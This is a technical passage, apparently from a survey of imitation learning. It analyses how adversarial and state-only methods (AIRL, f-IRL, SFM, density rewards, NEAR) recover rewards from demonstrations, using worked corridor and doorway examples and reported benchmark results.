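The corridor example shows why the random recordings are useful. Suppose the expert's video shows a bright corridor and the learner's shows a dark one, and each frame also shows whether the robot is on the charger. The expert is on the charger 81% of the time, and a learner that chooses actions at random is on it 22.5% of the time. For simplicity, the discriminator classifies single frames, and the reward is −log(1 − D).

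| What z contains | Learner's reward on the charger | Learner's reward elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting and charger | 0 | 0 |
| Charger only | 1.53 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If z includes the lighting, the discriminator can identify every learner frame by its darkness and rewards none of them. If z includes only information about the charger, the reward encourages the learner to drive there. If z includes neither, the learner's and expert's latent distributions match exactly, even though the random learner's return is 2.25 and the expert's is 8.1. The theorem doesn't apply in this last case because z no longer contains enough information about the state.

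Removing everything that reveals the source leads to the outcome in the last row, because being on the charger is a clue to the source. Most frames that show it come from the expert. It carries about 0.26 bits of information about the source here, so z can keep it under a limit of 0.99 bits but not under a limit of zero. Cetin and Celiktutan use a similar example to criticise an earlier method that aimed for zero. In random recordings, by contrast, the charger appears equally often in both corridors and only the lighting differs, so a limit of zero removes the lighting and keeps the charger.

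Their experiments are consistent with this. The table shows results when only the appearance differed, with a tilted camera for Reacher and changed colours for the pendulum. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert.

| Version of DisentanGAIL | Reacher | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Both constraints | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| First constraint only | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Penalty on all information about the source | 0.55 | 0.83 |
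| No constraint | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Both, with the first limit cut to 0.01 bits | 0.65 | 0.59 |

These scores are the best so far in each run, which inflates the results for every version, and the pendulum results are noisy. The first limit didn't need fine tuning, since values from 0.25 to 0.99 bits gave similar results on these two tests, though tighter limits left less information about the task's true reward in the codes.

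Nothing in LAIfO explicitly prevents its encoder from discarding too much of the image. If the encoder gave every image the same code, the discriminator would output 0.5 for everything, the critic would predict the resulting constant perfectly, and the encoder's loss would be zero. But training starts from a random network that preserves much of the image, and judging by the scores, this is usually enough. C-LAIfO's contrastive loss penalises a constant code, but it can still erase a detail such as colour if the alterations keep changing it.

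### Estimating the state of the body

Another solution is to decide in advance what the representation should contain. A robot can usually measure its own joint angles and speeds while a camera films it. Karnan and colleagues use the paired images and states to train a *state observer*, a network that estimates the body's state from three consecutive frames. Their method, VGAIfO-SO, applies the observer to the expert's video and gives the discriminator pairs of estimated states.

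The discriminator receives estimated states for both the expert and the learner, although the learner's true states are available. Karnan and colleagues found that this worked better than using the learner's true states. The likely reason is that the discriminator could otherwise identify the expert by the estimation errors.

The observer at first made large errors on the expert's frames because it had been trained only on the learner's clumsy movements, but the errors shrank as training went on. In six simulated tasks with two million practice steps, VGAIfO-SO outperformed an earlier image-classifying method and another video-based method. It performed nearly as well as imitation from the expert's true states on Hopper and two pendulum tasks, but not on HalfCheetah or Walker2D.

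An observer of this kind can't learn to encode lighting as a joint angle, but it also omits everything outside the robot. In the block-lifting task, it would encode the arm but not the red block, unless the learner also had sensors for the block's position. The method also assumes that the expert and the learner have the same body and that the camera films both from the same viewpoint.

### Pretrained representations

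A representation can also be trained before imitation begins. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) pretrains one on a small set of random state-only data, so that distances in latent space reflect how the environment moves from one state to another. The learner then minimises a Wasserstein distance in that space. It reached expert-level performance with one or a few state-only expert episodes. These episodes were records of states, not video, so the result doesn't show that the method would ignore irrelevant visual details.

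Other methods imitate in a latent space without using a discriminator's output as a reward. *Latent Diffusion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Xie, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner to predict future image codes and an inverse dynamics model to supply the actions. The planner can learn from video without actions. *CLAW* (2026) combines a world model with latent actions. Both methods produce a policy but no reward.

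Adversarial rewards are still used to train large models. *TAD* (October 2026) trains vision-language-action policies with a reward that a discriminator computes from a teacher's trajectories. It treats this reward as a proxy for the task and notes that a discriminator's accuracy and the policy's success can diverge.

### What remains after training

A discriminator that works in a latent space can still settle at an output of 0.5 when imitation succeeds, and LAIfO's reward is then 0.5 everywhere. The discriminator also needs the encoder from the same point in training, because the meaning of the latent representation z changes as the critic learns. The LAIfO and C-LAIfO experiments update both throughout and evaluate only the resulting policies, so they don't show that a new learner could train on the saved reward.

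A reusable reward should at least give high scores to new recordings of the same expert. Żołna and colleagues tested this with 25 demonstrations held out of training. Without the constraint on early frames, the discriminator's output approached 1 on the training demonstrations but was below 0.5 on the new ones, meaning that it classified them as the learner's. TRAIL's discriminator scored both sets similarly. This shows that it had not just memorised the training demonstrations, but it does not show that its scores would train a new robot.

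Some experiments added a reward written by a programmer to the one learned from video. Giammarino and colleagues trained a simulated hand to open a door, use a hammer and turn a pen, using the discriminator's score plus a sparse reward for success. When the expert's video had different colours, C-LAIfO scored 160 on the door task, compared with 96 for LAIfO. The sparse reward still defines the task after training, but the video only made that reward easier to learn from.

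The encoder may be more reusable than the discriminator. C-LAIfO's encoder grouped images from an environment not used in training much as it grouped the training images, so a new learner could perhaps keep the encoder and train a new discriminator on the old video. Karnan and colleagues' state observer is more clearly reusable because it outputs joint angles and speeds, which have a fixed meaning. It can convert the expert's video into a state-only demonstration for a method that recovers a reward.

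## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and the separation of reward from dynamics

A discriminator that ends up at 0.5 everywhere gives a new robot nothing to learn from. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) gets around this by putting the learner's own policy into the discriminator's formula. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from

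D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / [exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)],

where f is a trainable function and π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's current policy assigns to the action. The discriminator does not have to learn π, because the program computes it from the policy and fills it in. Training changes only f.

### What f converges to

Since 1 − D = π/(exp f + π), dividing D by 1 − D gives exp f/π, and therefore

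log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

AIRL uses this quantity as the policy's reward. The average of −log π over the policy's own actions is its entropy, so the learner maximises f plus an entropy bonus. The policy that maximises this objective is the soft-optimal policy for the reward f.

The ideal discriminator has D/(1 − D) = μᴱ(s,a)/μ^π(s,a). Setting this equal to exp f/π, and writing each occupancy as a state occupancy times a policy, gives

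f(s,a) = log πᴱ(a|s) + log[μᴱ(s)/μ^π(s)].

The last term compares how often the expert and the learner visit the state, and it becomes zero once the learner matches the expert. D is then 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but f equals log πᴱ(a|s), which is not constant. For a soft-optimal expert, this is Q(s,a) − V(s), the *advantage* A(s,a), which compares the value of taking an action now with the overall value of the state.

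### From whole trajectories to single steps

AIRL adapts an earlier theoretical proposal, GAN-GCL, which applies a discriminator of the same form to whole trajectories. The log-odds of a trajectory are the sum of f − log π over its steps, plus a constant, and AIRL uses only the term for a single step. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, points out that this is not the exact single-step classifier, which would have to account for every history that could lead to that step. The justification is that the resulting updates have the right form.

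The discriminator's training gradient is

average of (1 − D)∇f over expert data − average of D∇f over learner data.

When D is 0.5 everywhere, this is half the difference between the two averages of ∇f. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same difference to raise the reward of what the expert does and lower the reward of what the current policy does. Gleave and Toyer prove the correspondence for deterministic problems without discounting, if f is already the advantage for some reward and the learner's policy is soft-optimal for that reward. However, f is not guaranteed to have this form during training. *f-IRL* (2020) describes AIRL's gradient as biased for a related reason, and *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) concludes that the link to maximum-entropy IRL cannot be used to prove that AIRL converges. The results below therefore describe what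 AIRL recovers if training succeeds.

Fu and colleagues alternate between training the discriminator and the policy, as in GAIL, but they also train the discriminator on the learner's data from the previous 20 rounds. Otherwise f may stop penalising mistakes that the learner no longer makes but that a new robot training from scratch will make. The older data distorts f slightly until the old policies also match the expert, because the discriminator's formula uses the current π even when the data comes from an old policy.

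### Why an advantage is a poor reward elsewhere

Suppose the expert in the corridor is soft-optimal for the reward of 1 per step on the charger, with γ = 0.9. Solving the soft equations gives V = 15.51, 16.62 and 18.14 in cells 1, 2 and 3. These values are higher than the ordinary ones because they include the entropy bonus. The table shows what f would be after successful training.

| Move | Action | Expert's probability | f = advantage |
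|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | left or stay | 0.21 each | −1.55 |
| 1 → 2 | right | 0.58 | −0.55 |
| 2 → 1 | left | 0.07 | −2.66 |
| 2 → 2 | stay | 0.19 | −1.66 |
| 2 → 3 | right | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| 3 → 2 | left | 0.11 | −2.18 |
| 3 → 3 | right or stay | 0.44 each | −0.81 |

Staying on the charger scores less than driving right from cell 1, although only the charger has any true reward. This does no harm in the original corridor. But if a technician swaps the motor wires, pressing "right" in cell 2 takes the robot away from the charger, while f(2, right) is still −0.30, the highest score in the table.

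A soft-optimal robot that trains on this f will in fact copy the expert's button presses exactly, whatever the new dynamics are. To see this, try V(s) = 0 for every state. Then Q(s,a) = f(s,a) = log πᴱ(a|s), and

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) = log Σₐ πᴱ(a|s) = log 1 = 0,

so the guess is consistent. The soft equations have only one solution when γ is below 1, so this is it, and the new policy is exp(Q − V) = πᴱ. The dynamics have dropped out entirely. The robot with swapped wires presses "right" in cell 2 on 74% of its visits, just as a behavioural clone would.

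This version of AIRL recovers the advantage, which is a reward only in a technical sense. Kang notes that the advantage contains the same information as the expert's choice probabilities, which behavioural cloning already estimates. Fu and colleagues call it a "heavily entangled" reward because it scores each action by what was best in the training environment.

### Splitting f into a reward and a value

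Their remedy is to restrict the form of f while leaving π(a|s) in the discriminator:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is supposed to learn the reward, and h to absorb any potential shaping. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward is r(s), then Q(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s′), and the advantage is

A(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

This has the same form as f, so g = r and h = V fit perfectly. The corridor shows why nothing substantially different fits. In cell 2, the scores for moving right and for staying contain the same g(2) and the same −h(2). Their difference is therefore

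0.9 × [h(3) − h(2)] = −0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36,

which makes h(3) − h(2) equal to 1.51. The same comparison in cell 1 gives h(2) − h(1) = 1.11. Staying in a cell scores g(s) − 0.1h(s), so

g(3) − g(2) = (−0.81 + 1.66) + 0.1 × 1.51 = 1.00,

g(2) − g(1) = (−1.66 + 1.55) + 0.1 × 1.11 = 0.00.

The learned reward is the same in cells 1 and 2 and higher by 1 on the charger, so it matches the true reward up to a constant. The scores do not determine the constant, because adding c to every h and (1 − γ)c to every g leaves f unchanged. If training set h(1) to zero, g would be −1.55 in cells 1 and 2 and −0.55 on the charger. The constant does not change the best policy in a corridor where the robot runs forever.

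The calculation works because the robot can reach several cells from the same place, so those cells can be compared. Fu and colleagues require a general version of this property, called *decomposability*, and *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a different condition on the dynamics. When outcomes are random, f depends on where the robot happened to land, while the advantage depends only on the action. Gleave and Toyer point out that there may then be no function of s and s′ that equals the advantage, so f is at best a noisy estimate of it.

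Adding the shaping term would achieve little if g could also depend on the action. Kang shows that one can then choose any h at all and set

g(s,a) = log πᴱ(a|s) − γh(s′) + h(s),

and f will still be exactly right. Choosing h = 0, for example, makes g the advantage again. Fu and colleagues write the general formula with g(s,a), but their guarantee applies only when g is a function of the state.

### Disentangled rewards

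Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* from the dynamics if it gives the same soft-optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. The advantage in the corridor is not disentangled if the set includes the swapped wiring.

They then state two theorems. The first is that if the true reward is state-only, and a learned state-only reward gives the right policy in one decomposable environment, then the learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics, because the two rewards can differ only by a constant. Gleave and Toyer's version of the proof also requires deterministic dynamics. The second is a converse, that any reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.

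Their proof of the converse uses a world with three states, which we can call home, prize and trap. At home, button a leads to the prize and button b to the trap, and the robot returns home from either on the next step. The true reward is 1 in the prize state, −1 in the trap and 0 at home. We then add shaping with a potential equal to the true reward in each state. Fu and colleagues leave out discounting, but we use γ = 0.9 to keep the totals finite.

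| Move | True reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| home → prize | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| home → trap | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9 | −0.9 |
| prize → home | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| trap → home | −1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |

We can store the shaped reward as a function r′(s,s′) of the two states, as in the table, or as a function r′(s,a) of the state and the button, so that pressing a at home earns 0.9 and pressing b earns −0.9. The two are indistinguishable in the original world. If the buttons are swapped so that a leads to the trap, a robot that starts at home gets the following discounted totals.

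| Reward | Always press a | Always press b |
|---|---|---|
| True reward r(s) | −4.74 | 4.74 |
| Shaped reward as r′(s,s′) | −4.74 | 4.74 |
| Shaped reward as r′(s,a) | 4.74 | −4.74 |

A robot that trains on r′(s,a) will keep walking into the trap forever. One that trains on r′(s,s′) will switch to button b and reach the prize, because that reward depends on the move between states rather than the button pressed.

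This is not a lucky feature of the example. Along any endless sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because every potential except the first cancels (provided that the potentials are bounded). The sum is the same for every sequence, so it does not matter which dynamics produced it. Gleave and Toyer prove that the soft-optimal policy is also unchanged under all dynamics.

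To get the version that depends on the button, one must also replace s′ with the state that the action used to lead to. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* calls such steps *S′-redistribution*, a term for any change to a reward that preserves its average over the next state under one particular dynamics. The step is harmless as long as those dynamics stay the same.

### Is the converse true?

As stated, the second theorem is false. The reward r′(s,s′) in the example is disentangled for all dynamics but is not state-only, since leaving home earns 0.9 in one direction and −0.9 in the other. Fu and colleagues say their proof covers rewards that depend on the action or next state, but they test only a reward that depends on the state and action. They also quote Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem that shaping preserves the optimal policy, which rules out the claim, at least for ordinary optimal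 policies.

A weaker version is true. If the true reward is state-only and r′(s,a) is disentangled for all dynamics, then r′ must also be state-only. Consider dynamics under which every action in some state s leads to the same next state. These actions are equally good under the true reward, so they must be equally good under r′, and r′(s,a) must be the same for all of them. This argument applies to every state. It also shows that a disentangled reward r′(s,a,s′) cannot depend on the action once s and s′ are fixed.

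It can depend on the next state, but only through shaping. Gleave and Toyer show that if two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy under deterministic dynamics, then every possible move satisfies

r′(s,s′) = r(s) + γk(s′) − k(s)

for some function k, which might be different for each dynamics. To see that it is not, imagine a world where the robot in state s can either stay there or move to another state y, where it must then remain. Applying the equation to the move from s to itself gives

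k(s) = [r(s) − r′(s,s)]/(1 − γ),

and y has a formula of the same kind. Neither formula mentions the dynamics. We can build such a world for any pair of states, so a single potential k works for all of them.

The correct converse is therefore that a reward is disentangled for all dynamics only if it equals the true reward plus potential shaping that depends on the actual next state. If the reward must also be state-only, the potential must be constant, so the reward equals the true reward plus a constant.

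The full expression g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) has the same optimal policy as g under any dynamics, however badly h was trained, so users of AIRL need not follow the usual advice to keep g and discard h. In the corridor with swapped wires, the full expression gives −0.30 for reaching the charger from cell 2, whichever button the robot pressed. It also gives a sensible score to a new side passage from cell 1 to the charger, 0 + 0.9 × 18.14 − 15.51 = 0.81, although nobody used the passage during training. The ratio in a plain transition discriminator was undefined for that move.

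There are still practical reasons to prefer g. In a finite episode, the potentials do not cancel completely, and the remainder depends on the final state unless the final potential is zero. A potential from the old environment may also slow training in the new one by rewarding progress along a route that is now closed.

### Transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues tested whether rewards learned with AIRL transfer to a different environment. In each of three settings, they learned a reward in one environment and then trained a new policy on it in another.

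The first setting used randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where any action in state 0 earned a reward of 1 and actions in all other states earned 0. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward up to an additive constant. With a reward that could depend on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage. When the transition probabilities were redrawn at random, the state-only reward led to the same performance as the true one, while the state-action reward was only marginally better than acting at random. This would be expected if the state-action reward just reproduces the expert's old choices, which have no particular merit under unrelated transitions. If the transitions were noisy, as "randomly drawn transition matrices" suggests, the experiment also went beyond the deterministic case that the theorem covers.

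The second setting was a small maze in which a point had to reach a goal. It had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. The third setting used the four-legged Ant, which learned to run forwards. For the test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table shows average scores over five runs.

| Method | What carries over | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
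|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only | Reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action | Reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only | Reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action | Reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL | Policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true reward. The state-action reward encouraged the robot to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked. On the Ant, only the state-only reward produced forward movement. The original Ant ran sideways, but the disabled one turned to face its direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs. It could not have copied this gait, because no demonstration showed it.

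The comparison with GAIL is less informative than it looks because GAIL's policy was run in the new environment without further training, while AIRL's reward was used to train a policy there. State-action AIRL is the better comparison because its reward was also used for training in the new environment, and it failed too. GAN-GCL provides little evidence about state-only rewards because it imitated poorly even in the original environment.

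The Ant's score of 130.3 is also only 41% of what training on the true reward achieved. Fu and colleagues conclude that their rewards transfer effectively. That is fair for the maze, but the Ant result is better described as a partial success. They report no spread for the five runs and don't explain the gap. One possible factor is that g was linear in the continuous tasks, a weighted sum of its inputs, while h was a small neural network. A linear g may be too simple to capture the whole reward. Its simplicity may also have helped with transfer, because a weighted sum can encode few details of a path, but it evidently wasn't enough to make the state-action version transfer well.

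### What the restriction costs

A reward that cannot depend on actions can be a handicap even when the environment stays the same. Fu and colleagues also tested ordinary imitation, with 50 demonstrations and no change of environment.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
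| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |
| Random actions | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

On Half-Cheetah, the restriction cut AIRL's score from 1.01 to 0.67, on a scale where random behaviour is 0 and the expert is 1. The loss was smaller on Ant (0.82 to 0.73) and slight on the other two tasks.

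The standard rewards for these tasks subtract a penalty for large motor commands, which a state-only g can't represent. This probably explains some of the drop in performance on Half-Cheetah, but the other tasks have similar penalties and smaller drops, so training difficulties may also contribute. Fu and colleagues base their claim that AIRL imitates as well as GAIL on the state-action version, but they base their claim that its rewards transfer on the state-only version. They did not test transfer on Half-Cheetah, where the gap between the two versions was widest.

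### AIRL still needs the expert's actions

In state-only AIRL, "state-only" refers to the reward, which depends only on states. The method still needs the expert's actions, so it cannot learn from video alone. Its discriminator contains π(a|s), the probability that the learner's policy takes action a in state s, and training evaluates this term on the expert's data as well as the learner's. For the expert's data, that requires a record of the action taken at each step.

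Suppose the learner in the corridor presses "stay" on the charger 80% of the time and "right" 10% of the time. The demonstration contains the move 3 → 3, for which exp f should be 0.44. If the expert pressed "stay", then D = 0.44/(0.44 + 0.80) = 0.36, and the discriminator would attribute the step to the learner. If the expert pressed "right", then D = 0.44/(0.44 + 0.10) = 0.81, and it would attribute the step to the expert. The correct value cannot be determined from a state-only recording, even if g depends only on the state.

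Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, describe AIRL as incompatible with state-only demonstrations. Discussions of disentangled rewards often omit this limitation, perhaps because Fu and colleagues' experiments always had the actions available. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) uses the same discriminator as the 2017 version, with the same policy term, so it still requires actions.

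The state-only version needs more complete data than the state-action version. An unrestricted f(s,a) can be trained on state-action pairs, while g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) also requires the next state. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) uses the state-action form because the true next state is unavailable in many offline or partially observable problems, but it gives up the transfer guarantee as a result.

Gangwani and Peng select the learner's own trajectories whose states most resemble the expert's, then run AIRL on them, since their actions are known. If they instead guessed the expert's missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, as behavioural cloning from observation does, any errors in the guesses would enter the reward through π(a|s).

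## Recovering a reward from states alone

AIRL needs the expert's actions because its discriminator contains the learner's policy. *f-IRL* introduced a method of the same name that leaves the policy out. The expert provides only states, and the learned reward r(s) depends only on the state, so f-IRL is state-only in both senses. It also trains a classifier, but only to measure how far the learner's occupancy is from the expert's. The reward is a separate network. Each round of training has three steps:

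1. Train a soft-optimal policy on the current reward and record its trajectories.
2. Train a classifier on single states and use it to estimate the ratio u(s) = μᴱ(s)/μ(s), where μ is the learner's state occupancy.
3. Adjust the reward's parameters to reduce a divergence between μᴱ and μ.

Here the occupancies are plain shares of time, without discounting, over episodes of T steps after the start.

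### The gradient as a covariance

Step 3 is awkward because the reward affects the occupancy only indirectly, through the policy that trains on it. The f-IRL team proved that the gradient of the divergence with respect to the reward's parameters is

(1/αT) × cov( Σₜ h(u(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r(sₜ) ),

where α is the weight of the entropy bonus and the covariance is over the learner's trajectories. The second sum measures how much a small change in each parameter would raise a trajectory's total reward. The first measures how well the learner already covers the states on that trajectory. Its function h decreases with u, so the sum is low when the expert visits those states more than the learner does. The form of h depends on the divergence: −u for KL(μᴱ‖μ), 1 − log u for KL(μ‖μᴱ), and −log(1 + u) for Jensen–Shannon.

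In one example, a robot makes two moves, each of which can take it to either state A or state B. The reward is θ in A and 0 in B, and α is 1. The expert spends 80% of its time in A. With θ = 0, the learner spends half its time in each state, so u is 1.6 in A and 0.4 in B. The table uses h(u) = −u.

| Path | Probability | Sum of h | Visits to A (the sum of ∇r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1/4 | −3.2 | 2 |
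| A, B | 1/4 | −2.0 | 1 |
| B, A | 1/4 | −2.0 | 1 |
| B, B | 1/4 | −0.8 | 0 |

The averages of the last two columns are −2 and 1, so the covariance is (−1.2 × 1 + 0 + 0 + 1.2 × (−1))/4 = −0.6. Dividing by αT = 2 gives a gradient of −0.3, so gradient descent raises θ. The learner's share of time in A is exp θ/(1 + exp θ), which reaches 80% when θ = log 4, or about 1.39.

At that point both ratios are 1, every path has the same sum of h, and the covariance is zero. The reward therefore stops changing, with a value of 1.39 in A and 0 in B. A discriminator trained on the same data would output 0.5 for both states. f-IRL keeps a usable reward because it uses the ratio to correct the reward rather than as the reward itself.

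If the expert never left A, θ would keep growing. f-IRL limited the reward network's output to between −10 and 10, so with a near-perfect expert, the scale of the reward may partly reflect that limit.

The derivation also assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(total reward/α) times its probability under the dynamics. A soft-optimal policy produces this distribution when the dynamics are deterministic, but generally not when they are random, because a policy cannot make an action's high-reward outcomes more likely.

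### Retraining on the frozen reward

The f-IRL team tested the method on four simulated robots, using one expert trajectory for each. They then froze the learned reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The table gives returns under the true reward as a fraction of the expert's.

| Method | Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | Trained with the reward | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
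| f-IRL | New, on the frozen reward | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Trained with the reward | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | New, on the frozen reward | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

(The first row uses KL(μᴱ‖μ), and the second averages over all three divergences.) The frozen rewards worked as well as the original training.

Maximum-entropy IRL did nearly as well, and here it also used only the expert's states. In the two-state example, its update is the expert's share of time in A minus the learner's, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, the same step f-IRL takes. Maximum-entropy IRL scored low on Ant, but the standard deviation over three runs was almost as large as the mean, so one run probably failed. AIRL scored close to zero on three of the robots, but the team had replaced its reinforcement learning algorithm and could not get it to work, so the comparison is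 weak evidence about AIRL's reward.

In another experiment, the team gave f-IRL a target instead of demonstrations, which was that a point starting in the bottom-left corner of a square room should spend equal time everywhere. The learned reward increased with distance from that corner, since distant places need a higher reward to be visited as often as near ones. The reward therefore explains the behaviour of an agent that starts in that corner. An agent that started in the opposite corner would have little reason to leave it.

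### When matching states is enough

The f-IRL paper uses Fu and colleagues' theorem that a state-only reward can be recovered up to a constant, so it needs the theorem's decomposability condition. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) call this condition overly idealised in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The theorem assumes matching policies, but f-IRL matches only state occupancies. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) does not count matching state occupancies alone as imitation. For the clockwise expert on the ring of three states, even a constant reward brings f-IRL's loss to zero.

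That expert breaks the theorem's assumption that the true reward is state-only. The difficulty does not arise if the expert is soft-optimal for a state-only reward in a deterministic world, because two such rewards that produce the same average number of visits to every state also produce the same distribution over trajectories. But a real expert's goal may depend on direction or effort. In that case f-IRL will still return a state-only reward, and the loss can be low even though the reward is wrong.

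### Following the gap in expected features

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, avoid training either a discriminator or a reward network. Their method, SFM, describes each state by a vector of features φ(s). A policy's *successor features* ψ are the discounted sum of the features it can expect to meet. For the expert, SFM adds up the features along the recording, which requires no actions. It then rewards the learner with

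r(s) = φ(s) · (ψᴱ − ψ),

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Among all rewards that are weighted sums of the features, with weights of a given total size, this one separates the expert from the learner most clearly.

In the two-state example, if the features record only whether the robot is in A or B, and ψ is measured in shares of time, a learner that spends half its time in A gets a reward of 0.3 there and −0.3 in B. If it overshoots and spends 95% of its time in A, the rewards become −0.15 and 0.15, so SFM rewards it for leaving the state the expert prefers. Once the learner matches the expert, both rewards are zero.

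The reward in SFM is thus a direction of improvement for the current learner. Maximum-entropy IRL computes the same kind of gap but adds each one to the reward's parameters, and the running total settles at 1.39. SFM uses each gap for one small policy update and then discards it. SFM ends with a policy, and Jain and colleagues present its lack of an explicit reward model as an advantage.

SFM works well as an imitation method. The team tested it on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with one state-only demonstration and a million practice steps per task. Its average normalised return was 16% higher than its competitors', which included behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, two methods that use the expert's actions. SFM also did almost as well with a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, while the adversarial methods got considerably worse. The team had to write its own version of GAIfO,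 so that part of the comparison depends on how well they tuned it.

SFM learns its features during practice. Jain and colleagues tried six kinds of features, and the best came from a network that predicts the next state from the current features and the action. Because the features keep changing, a saved gap would be meaningless without the features from the same moment. SFM also has no special way to explore, so the gap is little help to a learner that never reaches the relevant states.

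### Using the expert's density as a reward

A simpler way to get a fixed reward is to model how common each state is in the expert's data and reward the learner for visiting common ones. Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, show what this leaves out. For any kind of occupancy,

−KL(μ‖μᴱ) = average of log μᴱ over the learner's visits + entropy of μ.

The log density is therefore the right fixed reward for imitation only if the learner also gets a bonus for spreading its visits widely across states. Without the bonus, the learner does best by finding the state the expert visited most often and staying there.

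Their method models state-action pairs, so it needs actions, but the identity also holds for states. When they almost switched off the part of the bonus that spreads visits across states, the HalfCheetah learner scored 5,697 against the expert's 4,142, but its policy moved further from the expert's. The expert spent most of its time running fast, so a learner that did only what the expert did most often ran even faster. The density model also has to be accurate. On Ant, one type of model had false peaks, and the learner moved towards them and scored 555. With another type, it scored 4,293.

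### A doorway that looks like a goal

The most common state in a set of demonstrations is not always a good place to be. For example, suppose a robot starts in one of eight offices, passes through the only doorway and parks on one of eight equally good charging pads. Each recording has one step in an office, one in the doorway and four on a pad. For comparison, the table includes a learner that picks its next location at random from those it can reach, including its current one. Neither the demonstrating robot nor the random learner can go back into an office.

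| Place | Expert's share | Log of that share | Random learner's share | Expert/learner | Expert minus learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each office | 2.1% | −3.87 | 4.1% | 0.51 | −2.0 points |
| Doorway | 16.7% | −1.79 | 31.7% | 0.53 | −15.0 points |
| Each pad | 8.3% | −2.48 | 4.4% | 1.88 | +3.9 points |

The doorway is twice as common as any one pad because every route goes through it, while the parking is divided among eight pads. If a robot is trained with the log of each state's share as its reward and γ = 0.9, its return from the doorway is −17.9 for staying there forever and −24.2 for parking on a pad. It will therefore stop in the doorway, although only the pads have any true reward.

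The ratio in f-IRL and the gap in SFM both favour the pads over the doorway, because a random learner passes through the doorway more often than the expert does. The entropy bonus has the same effect, since it turns log μᴱ into log(μᴱ/μ). But this correction depends on the current learner and isn't part of the saved density.

### NEAR

In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) model transitions instead of single states. They add random noise to the expert's transitions and train a network, the *energy function*, whose slope points back towards the originals. With their choice of sign, the energy is highest near the expert's data. Heavy noise produces a broad peak that can guide a learner that still performs poorly, and light noise produces a narrow peak around the expert's motion. NEAR fits the energy functions for all noise levels before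 the learner starts training. It then begins with the broadest function, switches to a narrower one when the learner's return has risen enough, and switches back if the return falls.

Modelling transitions fixes the doorway example as it stands, because the expert never stays in the doorway for two steps in a row. But the fix would fail if the robot always had to pause there for one extra step while a door opened, because "doorway to doorway" would then make up 1/6 of the recorded transitions, and staying on any one pad only 1/16. Diwan and colleagues observed a related problem. When the data contained transitions in both directions equally often, the policy tended to settle into locally optimal behaviour, presumably because going back scored as highly as going forward.

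The table shows the average pose error for NEAR and an adversarial motion prior (AMP) on a simulated humanoid, where lower is better.

| Motion | Expert clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

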